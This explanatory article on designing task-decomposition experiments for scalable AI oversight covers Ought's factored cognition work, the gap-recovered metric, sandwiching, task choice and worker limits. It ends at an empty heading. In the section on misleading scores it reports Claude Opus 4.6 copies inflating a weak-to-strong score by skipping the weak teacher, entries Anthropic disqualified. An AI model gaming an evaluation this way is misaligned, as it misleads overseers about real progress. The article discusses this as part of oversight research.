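# Designing and measuring task-decomposition experiments in AI oversight research

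## What a decomposition experiment is and what it measures

A decomposition experiment tests whether many workers, each of whom sees only a small piece of a problem, can together solve it when none of them could solve it alone. The workers may be people or language models. AI safety researchers run such experiments because several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on this being possible, at least for the kinds of question a supervisor will need to ask.

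Decomposition experiments are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

One response is to divide the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme, as producing the training signal for a hard question by combining the answers to easier sub-questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls task decomposition a core strategy for scalable oversight, but notes that empirical validation in the field remains limited. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it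 is unclear whether such schemes work at all for "fuzzy" research tasks, which are the ones that are hard to supervise.

### Factored cognition

The research non-profit Ought ran a series of these experiments between 2018 and 2020. It called the approach factored cognition, which means solving a thinking task by splitting it into small, mostly self-contained pieces done by workers who do not see the whole. *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but not a question about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 assistants, each an exact copy with 15 minutes of their own, who work so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the person has 10,100 helpers after two steps, and one can ask which questions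 the person still could not answer.

One reason the workers must not see the whole problem is that Ought wanted to record human reasoning as training data for a model. The record of a step is complete only if everything that went into it was in front of the worker at the time, whereas someone who has worked on a problem for a week knows things about it that aren't in any log.

Oversight schemes are meant for problems too large for any one supervisor, and results on such problems are hard to score. Experimenters therefore take a problem that one person can solve and withhold enough of it from each worker that none can solve it alone. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, described this in a 2019 talk as building a model situation. The factor of interest is the gap between a questioner who does not understand a topic and experts who do, and an experimenter can create that gap by letting only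 some people read an article. If a worker saw the whole article, the experiment would mostly measure how well she reads.

When a question is small enough for a few well-informed people to answer by talking to each other, they will do so better, and with far less work, than a large group of people who each see only part of it. Decomposition is worth the extra work only when no informed group can answer the question. An experiment on a small question stands in for that case, and its value depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

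### Ought's formal set-up

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* restates the question as a problem in algorithm design. It describes H, a helpful human who has 15 minutes to complete a task. She majored in computer science and has no other special knowledge beyond the instructions and training she receives beforehand. She receives the task as a string of text at a terminal and types a string back. If she runs out of time, the terminal returns "timeout". H is thus a function from text to text. The function is stateless, which means that nothing carries over from one call to the next, so any information a later call needs from an earlier one must be included in its text.

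An algorithm f(x, n) attempts a task x by making at most n calls to H. Between calls, f can run any computation. At the end, it returns a solution that depends on what it sent to H, what H returned and how it processed the replies. Ought asks whether some f can accomplish tasks that H cannot.

The set-up makes three simplifying assumptions: workers are well motivated, so nobody shirks or cheats; each is available only briefly, say for 15 minutes, and then leaves for good; and all have the same background knowledge. Real participants violate all three to some degree. For example, they return for a second session, remember the first and differ in skill.

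Ought calls a mechanism scalable if its solutions get better as its resources increase. The resources are hours of human work and the quality of any machine-learning components, and "better" means closer to the interests of whoever posed the task. Ought also tried out a much stronger statement:

*There is a simple f such that, for every task x and every alternative method g, there is some n for which f(x, n) solves x at least as well as g.*

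The same f must work for every task, but n can depend on both the task and the rival method, so absurdly large budgets are allowed. Ought did not regard this as a crisp technical question, because people often cannot tell which of two solutions to a complex task is better, and because f or g might contain ready-made solutions to some tasks. Ought also thought it reasonable to expect the claim to be false, because if it were true, a succession of strangers working for 15 minutes each could do any task that normally takes a person years of learning. It still kept the claim as a design target.

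No experiment comes close to testing that statement, because each one tests a single f on one kind of task at one or a few values of n. The worry about ready-made solutions still applies, however. If the experimenter solves the problem before writing the sub-questions, f already contains part of the solution, and a correct final answer is weak evidence about what a collection of H's can do.

### One tree, from root to leaves and back

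One of the estimation questions in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a very small frog. Ought's decomposition divides the frog's volume by the volume of one cell. The tree below adds a second level, with rough figures made up for illustration.

```
How many cells are in the frog?               A ÷ B = 9 million
├── A. What is the frog's volume?             8 × 3 × 3 = 72 mm³
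│   ├── A1. How long is the frog?             8 mm
│   └── A2. How wide is its body?             3 mm
└── B. What is the volume of one cell?        0.000008 mm³
```

The algorithm f sends the root question, how many cells a frog has, to a first worker. She doesn't know, so she replies with two sub-questions and a rule for combining their answers. f sends the first sub-question to a second worker, who treats the frog as a box and asks for its length and width. Two more workers look those up. A fifth finds that a cell is about 0.02 mm across and cubes that figure to estimate its volume. Once it has these answers, f multiplies the frog's dimensions to get 72 cubic millimetres, divides by the cell's volume, and returns nine million.

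That makes five nodes and five calls to H, at a depth of two. The combining steps need no calls because they are arithmetic, which f can do without H. If the sub-answers had been sentences to weigh against each other, f would have needed one more call to H with the question and the sub-answers pasted in, because the worker who asked for them is no longer available.

The tree also shows how the missing context can lead to errors. The worker at A2 does not know that f will square her answer. If she includes the legs and reports 6 mm, the final figure rises to 36 million. Someone doing the whole estimate alone might have noticed that a frog 8 mm long is unlikely to be 6 mm wide, but no worker in the tree sees both the length and the width.

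### Producing an answer and evaluating one

The frog tree produces an answer. Experimenters can also start with finished answers and decompose the task of checking them. Ought called these two approaches factored generation and factored evaluation. In Ought's illustration, a participant in a generation experiment lists all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in an evaluation experiment chooses the better of two proposed answers, "dog" or "cat". Stuhlmüller's talk gives a fuller example about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has not read the Wikipedia article on the project must decide whether it failed because of fundamental flaws or because military commanders opposed it, and both answers sound plausible. The sub-questions lead to a television programme whose makers built a small boat from the material. The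 last sub-question is a choice between two quotations, one of which reports the makers' doubts about building an aircraft carrier the same way, and this choice requires no knowledge of the subject.

Ought moved from generating answers to evaluating them in March 2019. Generating an answer to any interesting question had required extremely large decomposition trees, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Ought also saw no point in using decomposition to reproduce what experts or trained models could already do well, and training a model requires a signal for which of two outputs is better. The change affects how to read the scores, because a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess at the number of cells in a frog is almost never right.

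### Three conditions and the gap recovered

The frog question would make a poor experiment because a single H could probably do the whole estimate in her 15 minutes. An experimenter has to test this, so the usual comparison gives the same root questions to three kinds of answerer: one bounded worker, who answers alone under the limits that apply at every node; the tree of bounded workers; and an unbounded worker, who sees all the material and has ample time.

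Sandwiching is a similar design for oversight experiments. In the version described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), non-experts who understand a task but lack some crucial skill or knowledge try to get a model to do it well. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. In a decomposition experiment, the experimenter instead creates the non-experts by limiting participants' time or how much of the text they can read.

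From the three accuracies one can calculate the share of the distance that the tree closes:

**gap recovered = (tree − bounded) / (unbounded − bounded)**

Suppose that on 100 questions the bounded worker gets 55 right, the tree 73 and the unbounded worker 91. The tree gains 18 of a possible 36 points, so the gap recovered is 0.5. A value of 0 means the tree did no better than one bounded worker, and a negative value means that splitting the work made the results worse.

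The ratio has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues, who compared a weak model, a strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and a strong model trained on correct labels. They typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and roughly 10% on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. A score of 0.5 in their kind of study is not comparable with 0.5 in a decomposition experiment, because the gains come from different sources. A strong model may already be able to do the task, in which case the weak labels only have to elicit that ability. No worker in a decomposition tree has that ability, so any gain has to come from how the task is divided and the answers are combined.

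A small gap makes the ratio nearly meaningless. If a bounded worker scores 86%, a tree 88% and an unbounded worker 90%, the gap recovered is again 0.5, but on a set of 100 questions the tree has answered only two more correctly than the bounded worker. The standard error of an accuracy near 88% on 100 questions is about 3 points, or about 0.8 on the scale of the ratio, compared with 0.12 for the tree in the earlier example. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study of weak-to-strong training, used a pair of models chosen partly because the gap between them was substantial and the weaker one did better than chance. Before anyone builds a tree, it is worth checking that the root questions produce a substantial gap between the bounded and unbounded workers, and that the bounded worker does better than chance on them.

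The ratio can also mislead at its upper end. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that it usually falls between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. An unbounded worker is a person with more time, who can still tire or misread, so a tree can do better. In the first example, a tree that got 95 right would score 1.11. A tree can also score 1 while making many errors. If the bounded worker gets 55 right and both the tree and the unbounded worker get 61, the gap recovered is 1, but 39 of the tree's answers are wrong. Some experimenters take the unbounded workers' answers as the ground truth, as Ought (2020) did with experts who had read a whole film review. The unbounded accuracy is then 100% by construction, and a tree loses a point whenever it is right and the experts are wrong. Publishing the three raw accuracies beside the ratio requires no extra measurement and exposes most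 of these cases.

A high score can also come from something other than the method under test. In the Anthropic study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to raise the gap recovered and reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. One copy found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. The same problem arises in a tree when a worker recognises the article behind a sub-question and answers from memory, which raises the tree's accuracy even though the decomposition contributed nothing.

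Even a clean figure applies to only one budget. Scalability in Ought's sense concerns what happens as n grows, so assessing it requires measurements at several values of n.

### Exploratory runs and runs meant as evidence

Ought distinguished experiments that improve the method from experiments that provide evidence on whether factored cognition works. *Foundations*, part of Ought's progress update for the end of 2018, describes all of Ought's experiments up to then as exploratory. Ought ran them to refine the software, the strategies and the choice of questions, and to build intuition. It did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

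Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants at a time. Most of the sessions were spent on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when divided, so the group finished only a few of those it attempted. An unfinished tree therefore reflects the one-hour limit more than it reflects decomposition. In a parallel series, participants worked on programming puzzles in relay, ten minutes each, and solved 4 of 40. But some of them could not have solved the puzzles undivided either, and without an unbounded condition Ought could not tell which failures the division caused. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

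In an exploratory run, the experimenter can change the instructions halfway through, drop a rule that makes participants frantic, or let the same people practise on one type of question until they get good at it. Any of these would spoil a run meant as evidence. For that kind of run, the experimenter fixes the questions, the limits on workers, the instructions, the number of answers per node and the scoring rule before collecting data, and states what result would count as failure. Ought's 2020 experiment on arguments was still exploratory by this standard, as Ought acknowledged. Ought had chosen its scoring thresholds after seeing the data and adjusted the judges' instructions along the way, and it listed both as things to settle in advance next time. Stuhlmüller said in 2019 that finding a set-up that could yield any evidence on the question had taken about six months of iteration, and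 that many possible experiments are busy work.

Even in a well-planned run, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because the claim behind factored cognition is that some good enough decomposition f exists. A tree that succeeds under tight limits supports the claim for that kind of question. A tree that fails shows only that one f was not good enough at one budget n, and a defender can always propose a better decomposition or a bigger budget. A failure starts to count against the claim when the experimenter has tried hard to find a good f and has shown, with the unbounded condition, that the questions were answerable.

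## Choosing tasks whose answers can be checked

Few questions suit a comparison between a bounded worker, a tree and an unbounded worker. The experimenter must be able to check the final answer. One bounded worker should usually get it wrong, and someone with all the material and ample time should usually get it right. Nobody should be able to guess the answer from general knowledge, and the question should not already show how to break it into parts.

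If the experimenter can't check the answers, she has to ask people which ones they find convincing. A decomposition tree that produces convincing but wrong answers will then score well, even though those are the answers a supervisor most needs to catch.

The requirements on the two kinds of worker create the gap between them. Without that gap, a tree's success doesn't show that dividing the task helped, and its failure may have other causes, as in Ought's programming relay.

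Guessing is easier to overlook. A worker asked whether a critic admired *Citizen Kane* can say yes without reading a review and will usually be right, so a tree built on that question gets credit for general knowledge. Experimenters can check for this with a blind baseline, in which workers see the question but none of the evidence. Ought ran one in 2020 for its claims about film reviews. Workers who saw only the claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51, and their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. General knowledge therefore could not explain whatever accuracy the trees achieved.

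Factored cognition requires workers to find their own way of dividing a problem, so a question with an obvious decomposition is a poor test of it. People learn at school how to split 4,817 × 362 into small multiplications, and a tree that gets the product right shows only that they can follow a known method. Ought thought it would learn little from watching participants work through sub-questions that decomposition could clearly handle, so it let an oracle, a participant with full information and no time limit, answer those directly.

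Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* adds two practical requirements. A task should need no more calls to workers than it takes to exercise the capability being tested, and it should be rich enough that solutions visibly improve as the budget grows. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a very small task tends to be either solved completely or not at all.

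### How the usual tasks compare

| Task | Source of the right answer | Bounded worker fails? | Unbounded worker succeeds? | Guessable? | Decomposition known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and synthetic functions | Calculation | Yes, if the numbers are large enough | Yes, with care | Almost never | Yes |
| Programming puzzles | Automatic tests | Usually | Depends on skill | Rarely | Often, once someone recognises the type |
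| Exam reading questions | Published key | Only under tight limits | Usually | Sometimes, from the options | No |
| Claims about film reviews | Experts who read the review | Yes | Mostly, but some claims are ambiguous | Not in Ought's blind baseline | Partly, if the author had a tree in mind |
| Questions on long stories | Key by people who read the story | On about half, under tight limits | Yes, about 93% | One time in four | Partly, as a search for the right passage |

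Arithmetic is convenient because a program can generate endless examples. EleutherAI, a research group that tested decomposition with GPT-3, also valued arithmetic because GPT-3 could not do even simple sums.

Automatic tests check a program's output on a set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass if none of those inputs expose its mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore takes its programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection whose makers had a language model write better tests, so that fewer wrong programs pass and fewer correct ones fail.

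Long stories come closest to meeting all the requirements. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions meant to be impossible to answer by skimming. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the people who wrote and validated the questions had read the whole passage. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. Without such limits, human accuracy was 93.5%, while the best models at the time reached 55.4%.

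QuALITY is weakest in the last column of the table. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, reused 202 QuALITY questions about 20 stories and found that most could be answered by extracting the right paragraphs. If so, one decomposition fits nearly every question: give each worker a page, ask whether it bears on the question, and pass the relevant pages to a final worker. A tree that does this well shows that a group can find a passage, but it is much weaker evidence that the group can reason about a story none of its members has read in full.

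*L-Eval* added questions that do depend on the whole text, such as how many words the story contains or who speaks its longest line of dialogue. But these have the same fault as the multiplication, because it is obvious how to break them down. For example, you can count the words in a story by counting each page and adding up the totals.

The same problem arises in research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helps less on QuALITY when the judge can see the passage. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the debaters fetching evidence from the passage. The choice of questions can also determine whether an effect appears. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that on QuALITY and a set of logic problems, overseers did better in debates as their general ability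 rose, but that their performance stayed mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

### Clean answers and open-ended questions

Tasks with the most clear-cut answers tend to be ones that somebody already knows how to break into steps. If an experimenter can compute the right answer to any number of questions, the program that does so is a decomposition of the task. Puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check are a partial exception, since a computer can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third without a method for finding them.

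Ought produced an extreme case of this in 2018. One of its engineers, Derek Elkins, built a question-answering system that replays recorded human steps whenever the same situation comes up again. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After a person worked through two small expressions, the system could evaluate every other one without further human help. The framework can therefore run any algorithm, so success on a task with a known algorithm was certain from the start. It is still an open question whether people working in short stretches can come up with the algorithm.

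The questions that motivate this research, such as whether a research plan is sound or a policy is wise, have no answer key, and well-informed people disagree about them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, faced a similar problem when they wrote questions for an experiment on prior beliefs. They wanted topics on which people already held opinions, but those that provoke the strongest opinions, such as polarised political topics, often lack an objective answer to score against.

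In 2018 Ought proposed studying open-ended tasks through "challenge problems", chosen because they seemed likely to push decomposition to its limits. The problems were meant to help answer whether factored cognition can match what one person can do over a long period on essentially all important tasks, and whether it can outperform other systematic methods given a large enough budget. They included puzzles that people give up on and then solve in the shower the next day, textbook exercises, fact-checking politicians' statements, planning a holiday and prioritising somebody's tasks.

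One of Ought's examples is the textbook exercise "Show that there are no wffs of length 6". A wff is a well-formed formula of symbolic logic. In a common notation, a single letter is a formula of length 1, and negating a formula or joining two formulas adds three symbols (two brackets and a negation sign or connective). Every other formula therefore has at least four symbols, so none has length 2 or 3. A formula of length 6 would have to negate one of length 3 or join one of length 1 with one of length 2, and neither is possible.

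Someone who has read the preceding pages can find that proof in a few minutes, and anyone who knows the definitions can check it. A capable worker could probably learn enough in 15 minutes to find it alone, so this exercise may be too easy. A reader who reaches the middle of the book has solved dozens of simpler exercises and picked up habits and concepts that she could not easily write down. To solve an exercise from that point, a tree of people who have never opened the book would have to reproduce the effect of that practice in notes that strangers can use.

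Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises by decomposition without additional tricks, and doubted that Ought did either. Ought had discussed early on how to build much larger trees, for example by automating the choice of decomposition or by storing and reusing strategies. Shah also thought that Ought picked such tasks because a success would support a case for safety, not because a failure would refute factored cognition. These tasks make poor first experiments, because researchers learn almost nothing from the failure of a twenty-person tree if everyone expected it to fail.

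Ought's experiments used easier material. In 2018 it judged that its work on exam reading questions had probably not yet reached "the hard core of factored cognition". Questions about a text are a compromise because they can require interpretation, as in "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?", but people who have read the book can supply a reference answer for scoring.

### Sandwiching

Oversight researchers want to study how to supervise systems that outperform people, but they still need someone who can check the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed looking for tasks on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than specialists. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between those of the two groups.

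Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or wrong. People without medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. They adjust their methods until they are satisfied, and then doctors evaluate the result. The researchers then revise the technique and start another round. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without doctors having to check the result.

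The specialists have to stay out of the process until the end because nobody will be able to fill their role once a system outperforms all of them. Cotra agreed with a commenter who insisted that they be kept out of training entirely. The commenter thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good, and distrusted any version of the project scored only by human feedback. Checking results against withheld specialist answers partly addresses that objection, as long as the specialists can see what the non-experts miss.

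Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first test, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced specialists. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a limit of 5 minutes per question. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model and a different 100 without it.

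| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four participants with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individual participants with the model recovered 0.55 of the gap to expert performance on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. The MMLU result is only rough because its expert score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

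Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from the results for each task. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, which they attributed to unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading. People who can already do the task don't belong in a sandwiching experiment, but including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, and the model's best result on MMLU would have led by only three points. Excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

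Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system won't be able to do. They seem to have learned little from the answers, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. However, seeing the answers did spare them the hardest part of the original problem, which is deciding without feedback whether a method has become reliable.

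The main limitation for decomposition research is that the chat model had the whole story, so participants had to extract and verify information it already had. A decomposition experiment can reuse the withheld answers and the gap between readers and non-readers, but it has to remove the fully informed party.

Later studies have kept the layered design but questioned its tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compares the gains that Bowman and colleagues found with other work on human-AI collaboration, where the benefits depended heavily on the task. Carro and colleagues accept that no current experiment fully reproduces the situation it is meant to represent. They say that QuALITY is popular because it makes an asymmetry easy to simulate, although its reading task is not particularly complex, and that MMLU mostly requires retrieving facts. They make the same criticism of their own questions,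 which are hard because of their subject matter and don't require a long chain of reasoning. Decomposition trees are supposed to supply such a chain, so tasks that don't need one would hardly test them.

The size of the gap also affects which method appears to work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models resolve their disagreement step by step. That procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. An experimenter who tested only one judge could have confidently favored either method, depending on the judge.

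### Errors in the answer key

Experts make mistakes, and some claims have no definite truth value. Ought labeled a claim about a film review true or false only if an expert who had read the whole review was at least 90% sure. But when Ought examined the 21 trees that its workers had misclassified, it found 5 claims labeled true whose truth was ambiguous and 3 labeled false that were "not necessarily false". The label was therefore open to doubt in 8 of the 21 cases, though other faults often contributed to the misclassification. Ought's remedy was to have several people review each claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

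Random errors do less damage than one might expect. If the key is wrong on a fraction e of yes-or-no questions, independently of how anyone answers, a worker whose true accuracy is a will have a

**measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × a**

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the bounded worker's true accuracy of 55% is measured as 54%, the tree's 73% as 68.4%, and the unbounded worker's 91% as 82.8%. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the fraction of the gap recovered is still 0.5. But the gap between the bounded and unbounded workers narrows from 36 points to about 29, so the experimenter needs more questions to measure it as precisely.

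Errors that readers share are more serious. If the person who wrote the answer key and the unbounded workers all take an ironic sentence literally, their agreement looks like accuracy.

Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them. One pair shows why this is risky. The statement marked true says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The statement marked false says that the country publicly funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and later changed its priorities. But the ban applied to supersonic flight over land, and Concorde carried passengers to New York from 1977. The government had also funded a supersonic airliner at Boeing until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this history might well choose the statement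 marked false.

A different bias arises when the same person writes a claim and builds the tree that supports it. In Ought's experiment, each expert did both, under instructions to write claims that a tree of depth 2 could best support. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Claims that need a longer argument, or whose support is spread thinly over the whole review, would rarely have made it into the sample. The measured accuracy therefore applies to claims that someone had already found a way to decompose, and Ought said it did not expect its results to hold for a broad set of claims.

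Ought recommended sampling claims independently of the trees. For example, one person could write claims after reading the text, a second could label them without seeing the first person's labels, and a third could build trees for a random selection. Some of the selected claims will have no good small tree, but they should stay in the sample and count as failures, because the experiment is partly meant to measure the share of questions for which decomposition fails. Ought also warned that untrained experts might argue less well for false claims than for true ones, in which case workers could score well by noticing clumsy arguments.

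### Keeping tasks difficult as models improve

If the workers are models, a task that once separated a bounded worker from an unbounded one may stop doing so within months. A current model can solve SAT reading questions and many of the programming puzzles from 2018 in one call. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks in 2026 and found that most were either saturated, meaning models already scored close to the maximum, or noisily labelled. They chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, because these were the hardest benchmarks they could find that a program could mark.

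They also had each model attempt the problems alone, a measurement that a decomposition experiment needs before it starts. The gap was wide on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. On the programming problems, one pair of models scored 65% and 74%, which leaves little room for any method to show an improvement.

An experimenter can restore the gap with harder questions or with weaker workers, such as a smaller model or one that sees less of the text. Either way, she will probably test a pool of questions and keep the ones the bounded worker fails, which introduces a new error. Suppose a bounded worker has a 55% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. It will fail about 90 of them. If the experimenter runs the same worker again on those 90, it will get about 50 right, and a tree that does no better will seem to have solved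 50 questions that the worker couldn't. The bounded score therefore has to come from a fresh run on the selected questions. Bowman and colleagues faced the same problem with participants, since they excluded two because of the same scores they later reported.

Writing new questions is one way to avoid testing models on material they saw in training. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each question paired a true statement with a false one of about the same length and level of detail. Before any debate, people chose correctly 48% of the time, about what guessing would give, while models that had received no instructions about what to believe got almost 80%. Although the questions were new, the facts behind them were probably in the models' training data. Experiments that use models as workers therefore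 need a new document, such as an unpublished story or a report written for the experiment, and questions that can be answered only from its text.

Generated tasks are easier to produce, and an experimenter can make them harder by changing one setting, such as the number of digits or proof steps. They are useful for finding the length or depth at which a tree begins to lose information. But whoever writes the generator also knows how to reverse it, so new documents with independently written questions are a better test of whether workers can find a decomposition for themselves.

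## Limiting the time, text and memory each worker has

Experimenters limit each worker's time, text and memory so that no one worker sees the whole problem. These limits define the bounded worker in the comparison. If they are too loose, one worker can solve the problem alone and a tree of workers adds nothing. Limits so tight that nobody can complete even a small step make the tree fail for a reason that has little to do with how well the question can be divided.

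### What an experimenter can limit

A time limit represents a supervisor who can spare only a few minutes for any one part of a large problem. Ought noted in a May 2018 talk that short sessions also help keep the record of a worker's reasoning complete. Software can enforce the limit by closing the page when time runs out. But some people can do much more than others in the same time. The participant who scored 89% on QuALITY under Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit read so fast that the limit hardly affected the result.

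A text limit caps the characters or tokens that a worker may read or write, to simulate a task with more material than one person could handle. The cap on reading should cover everything on the worker's screen, including the question, any source text and the answers to sub-questions. Answers need a cap too, because another worker has to read them. Workers can fit more meaning into the same number of characters by dropping vowels or agreeing on codes. To prevent this, an experimenter can require ordinary sentences and check the logs.

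Some designs also limit the number of actions. In Ought's 2019 set-up, a judge could read at most 650 characters of text and ask at most six questions before choosing between two answers. The cap on questions represents a limited supply of help and stops each node from branching indefinitely. It also needs a cap on question length, because a judge can otherwise easily get round it by combining several questions into one, such as "What does the reviewer think of the plot, the acting and the music?"

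Tools can undo all of these limits. A worker who is allowed to read only 400 characters of a story, but can search all of it for a name, may find the right sentence without any help from the tree. The experimenter can remove the search function, or also give it to the lone bounded worker so that both sides of the comparison benefit. Rules about tools are hard to enforce when participants work from home and can open another browser tab. Using documents that aren't online reduces this problem.

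Memory is the hardest thing to limit in people, because no software can make someone forget a node she has already seen. Ought's formal worker H forgets everything between calls, which represents a helper who could be anybody. An experimenter can approximate this by giving every node to a new person or, with a smaller group, by never giving anyone two nodes from the same tree.

### A workspace in Mosaic

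Ought ran its 2018 experiments on recursive question-answering in Mosaic, a web app that enforced several of these limits. Each workspace was a page that showed one question with any sub-questions and their answers. According to Ought, each workspace had a time budget, which a worker could use to work on the question or pass on to sub-questions.

Suppose that the root question asks why a character in an exam passage returned a letter unopened, and that its workspace has a budget of 600 seconds. (The question and the figures are made up.)

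1. The scheduler, the part of the software that hands out work, shows the workspace to a worker, and the clock starts to run.
2. After 40 seconds she decides that she needs to know who sent the letter and how the two people had parted. She asks both as sub-questions and gives each 200 seconds, which leaves 160.
3. The scheduler sends the sub-questions to other workers, who can reply or ask sub-questions of their own. It holds back the parent workspace until both answers arrive.
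4. One sub-question takes 120 seconds and the other takes all 200. The 80 unused seconds go back to the parent, which now has 240.
5. A worker opens the parent workspace again, reads the two answers and replies to the root question.

The scheduler also kept two people from working in the same workspace and spread the work evenly across root questions. Mosaic's first version had no scheduler, and Ought had used it only for informal tests in which one person did the whole breakdown. That person knew the root question at every step, so the tests could not show how much harder the task becomes when workers are isolated. Ought then planned to have a human manager distribute the work, but this was harder for the manager than expected.

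If the first worker also carries out step 5 and waits for the answers with her clock stopped, she can keep thinking about the letter without using up her time. If her clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within her few minutes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* considers a third option, in which she writes a small program in advance to combine the answers, but this restricts what she can do with them. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to somebody else after each sub-question. The new worker doesn't know what the first one was thinking, so the first has to leave notes.

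The budget rule in the example, under which a parent loses only what its sub-questions use, also comes from the taxonomy. It guarantees that the tree never uses more than 600 seconds in total. It also ends the recursion, as long as every sub-question gets less than its parent had. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype from 2018, had no budgets and needed a separate check to stop its automated steps from looping forever.

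A budget for the tree does not limit individual workers. A worker who holds 600 seconds could use them all to answer the exam question herself. Each workspace therefore also needs its own limit, which was 90 seconds in most of Ought's sessions.

### Pointers

If workers can exchange only plain text, they can't ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the question would have to contain the whole novel. Ought solved this with pointers, short labels that each refer to a text without showing it. In Patchwork, a worker can ask a sub-question, rewrite her notes, unlock a pointer to see its text, or reply. She can also include a locked pointer in a sub-question without reading the text it refers to.

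Ought's taxonomy gives the example of a worker who has to summarise a book. At first she sees only the instruction and pointer #1. Opening #1 shows the first sentence and pointer #2, opening #2 shows the next sentence and pointer #3, and so on. She could keep opening pointers until she has read the whole book, so the experimenter has to make each opening count against a limit.

The obvious rule is to deduct the number of characters a pointer reveals from the reading limit of the worker who opens it. Passing a pointer on should use up only the length of its label. If opening a pointer instead counted as one action regardless of length, a single pointer could reveal a whole chapter. Suppose that a 5,000-character film review is split into 25 pieces of 200 characters, and that each worker may read 400 characters. After reading a 100-character question, a worker can open one piece and has 100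 characters left for an answer from somebody else.

A person remembers what she read after she closes a pointer, so her limit has to count everything she has opened, including pointers she has since closed. A language model that starts afresh at each action retains nothing, so limiting what it can see at any one moment is enough. Ought's taxonomy specifies this second kind of limit, a fixed maximum size for the visible part of a workspace.

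Labels can also reveal information. A worker who sees a pointer called "the butler's confession" can answer some questions without opening it. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* suggests that software could generate a name for every paragraph, list item and link. If those names are plain numbers, they reveal only the order of the pieces and roughly how many there are.

### The exam-reading sessions

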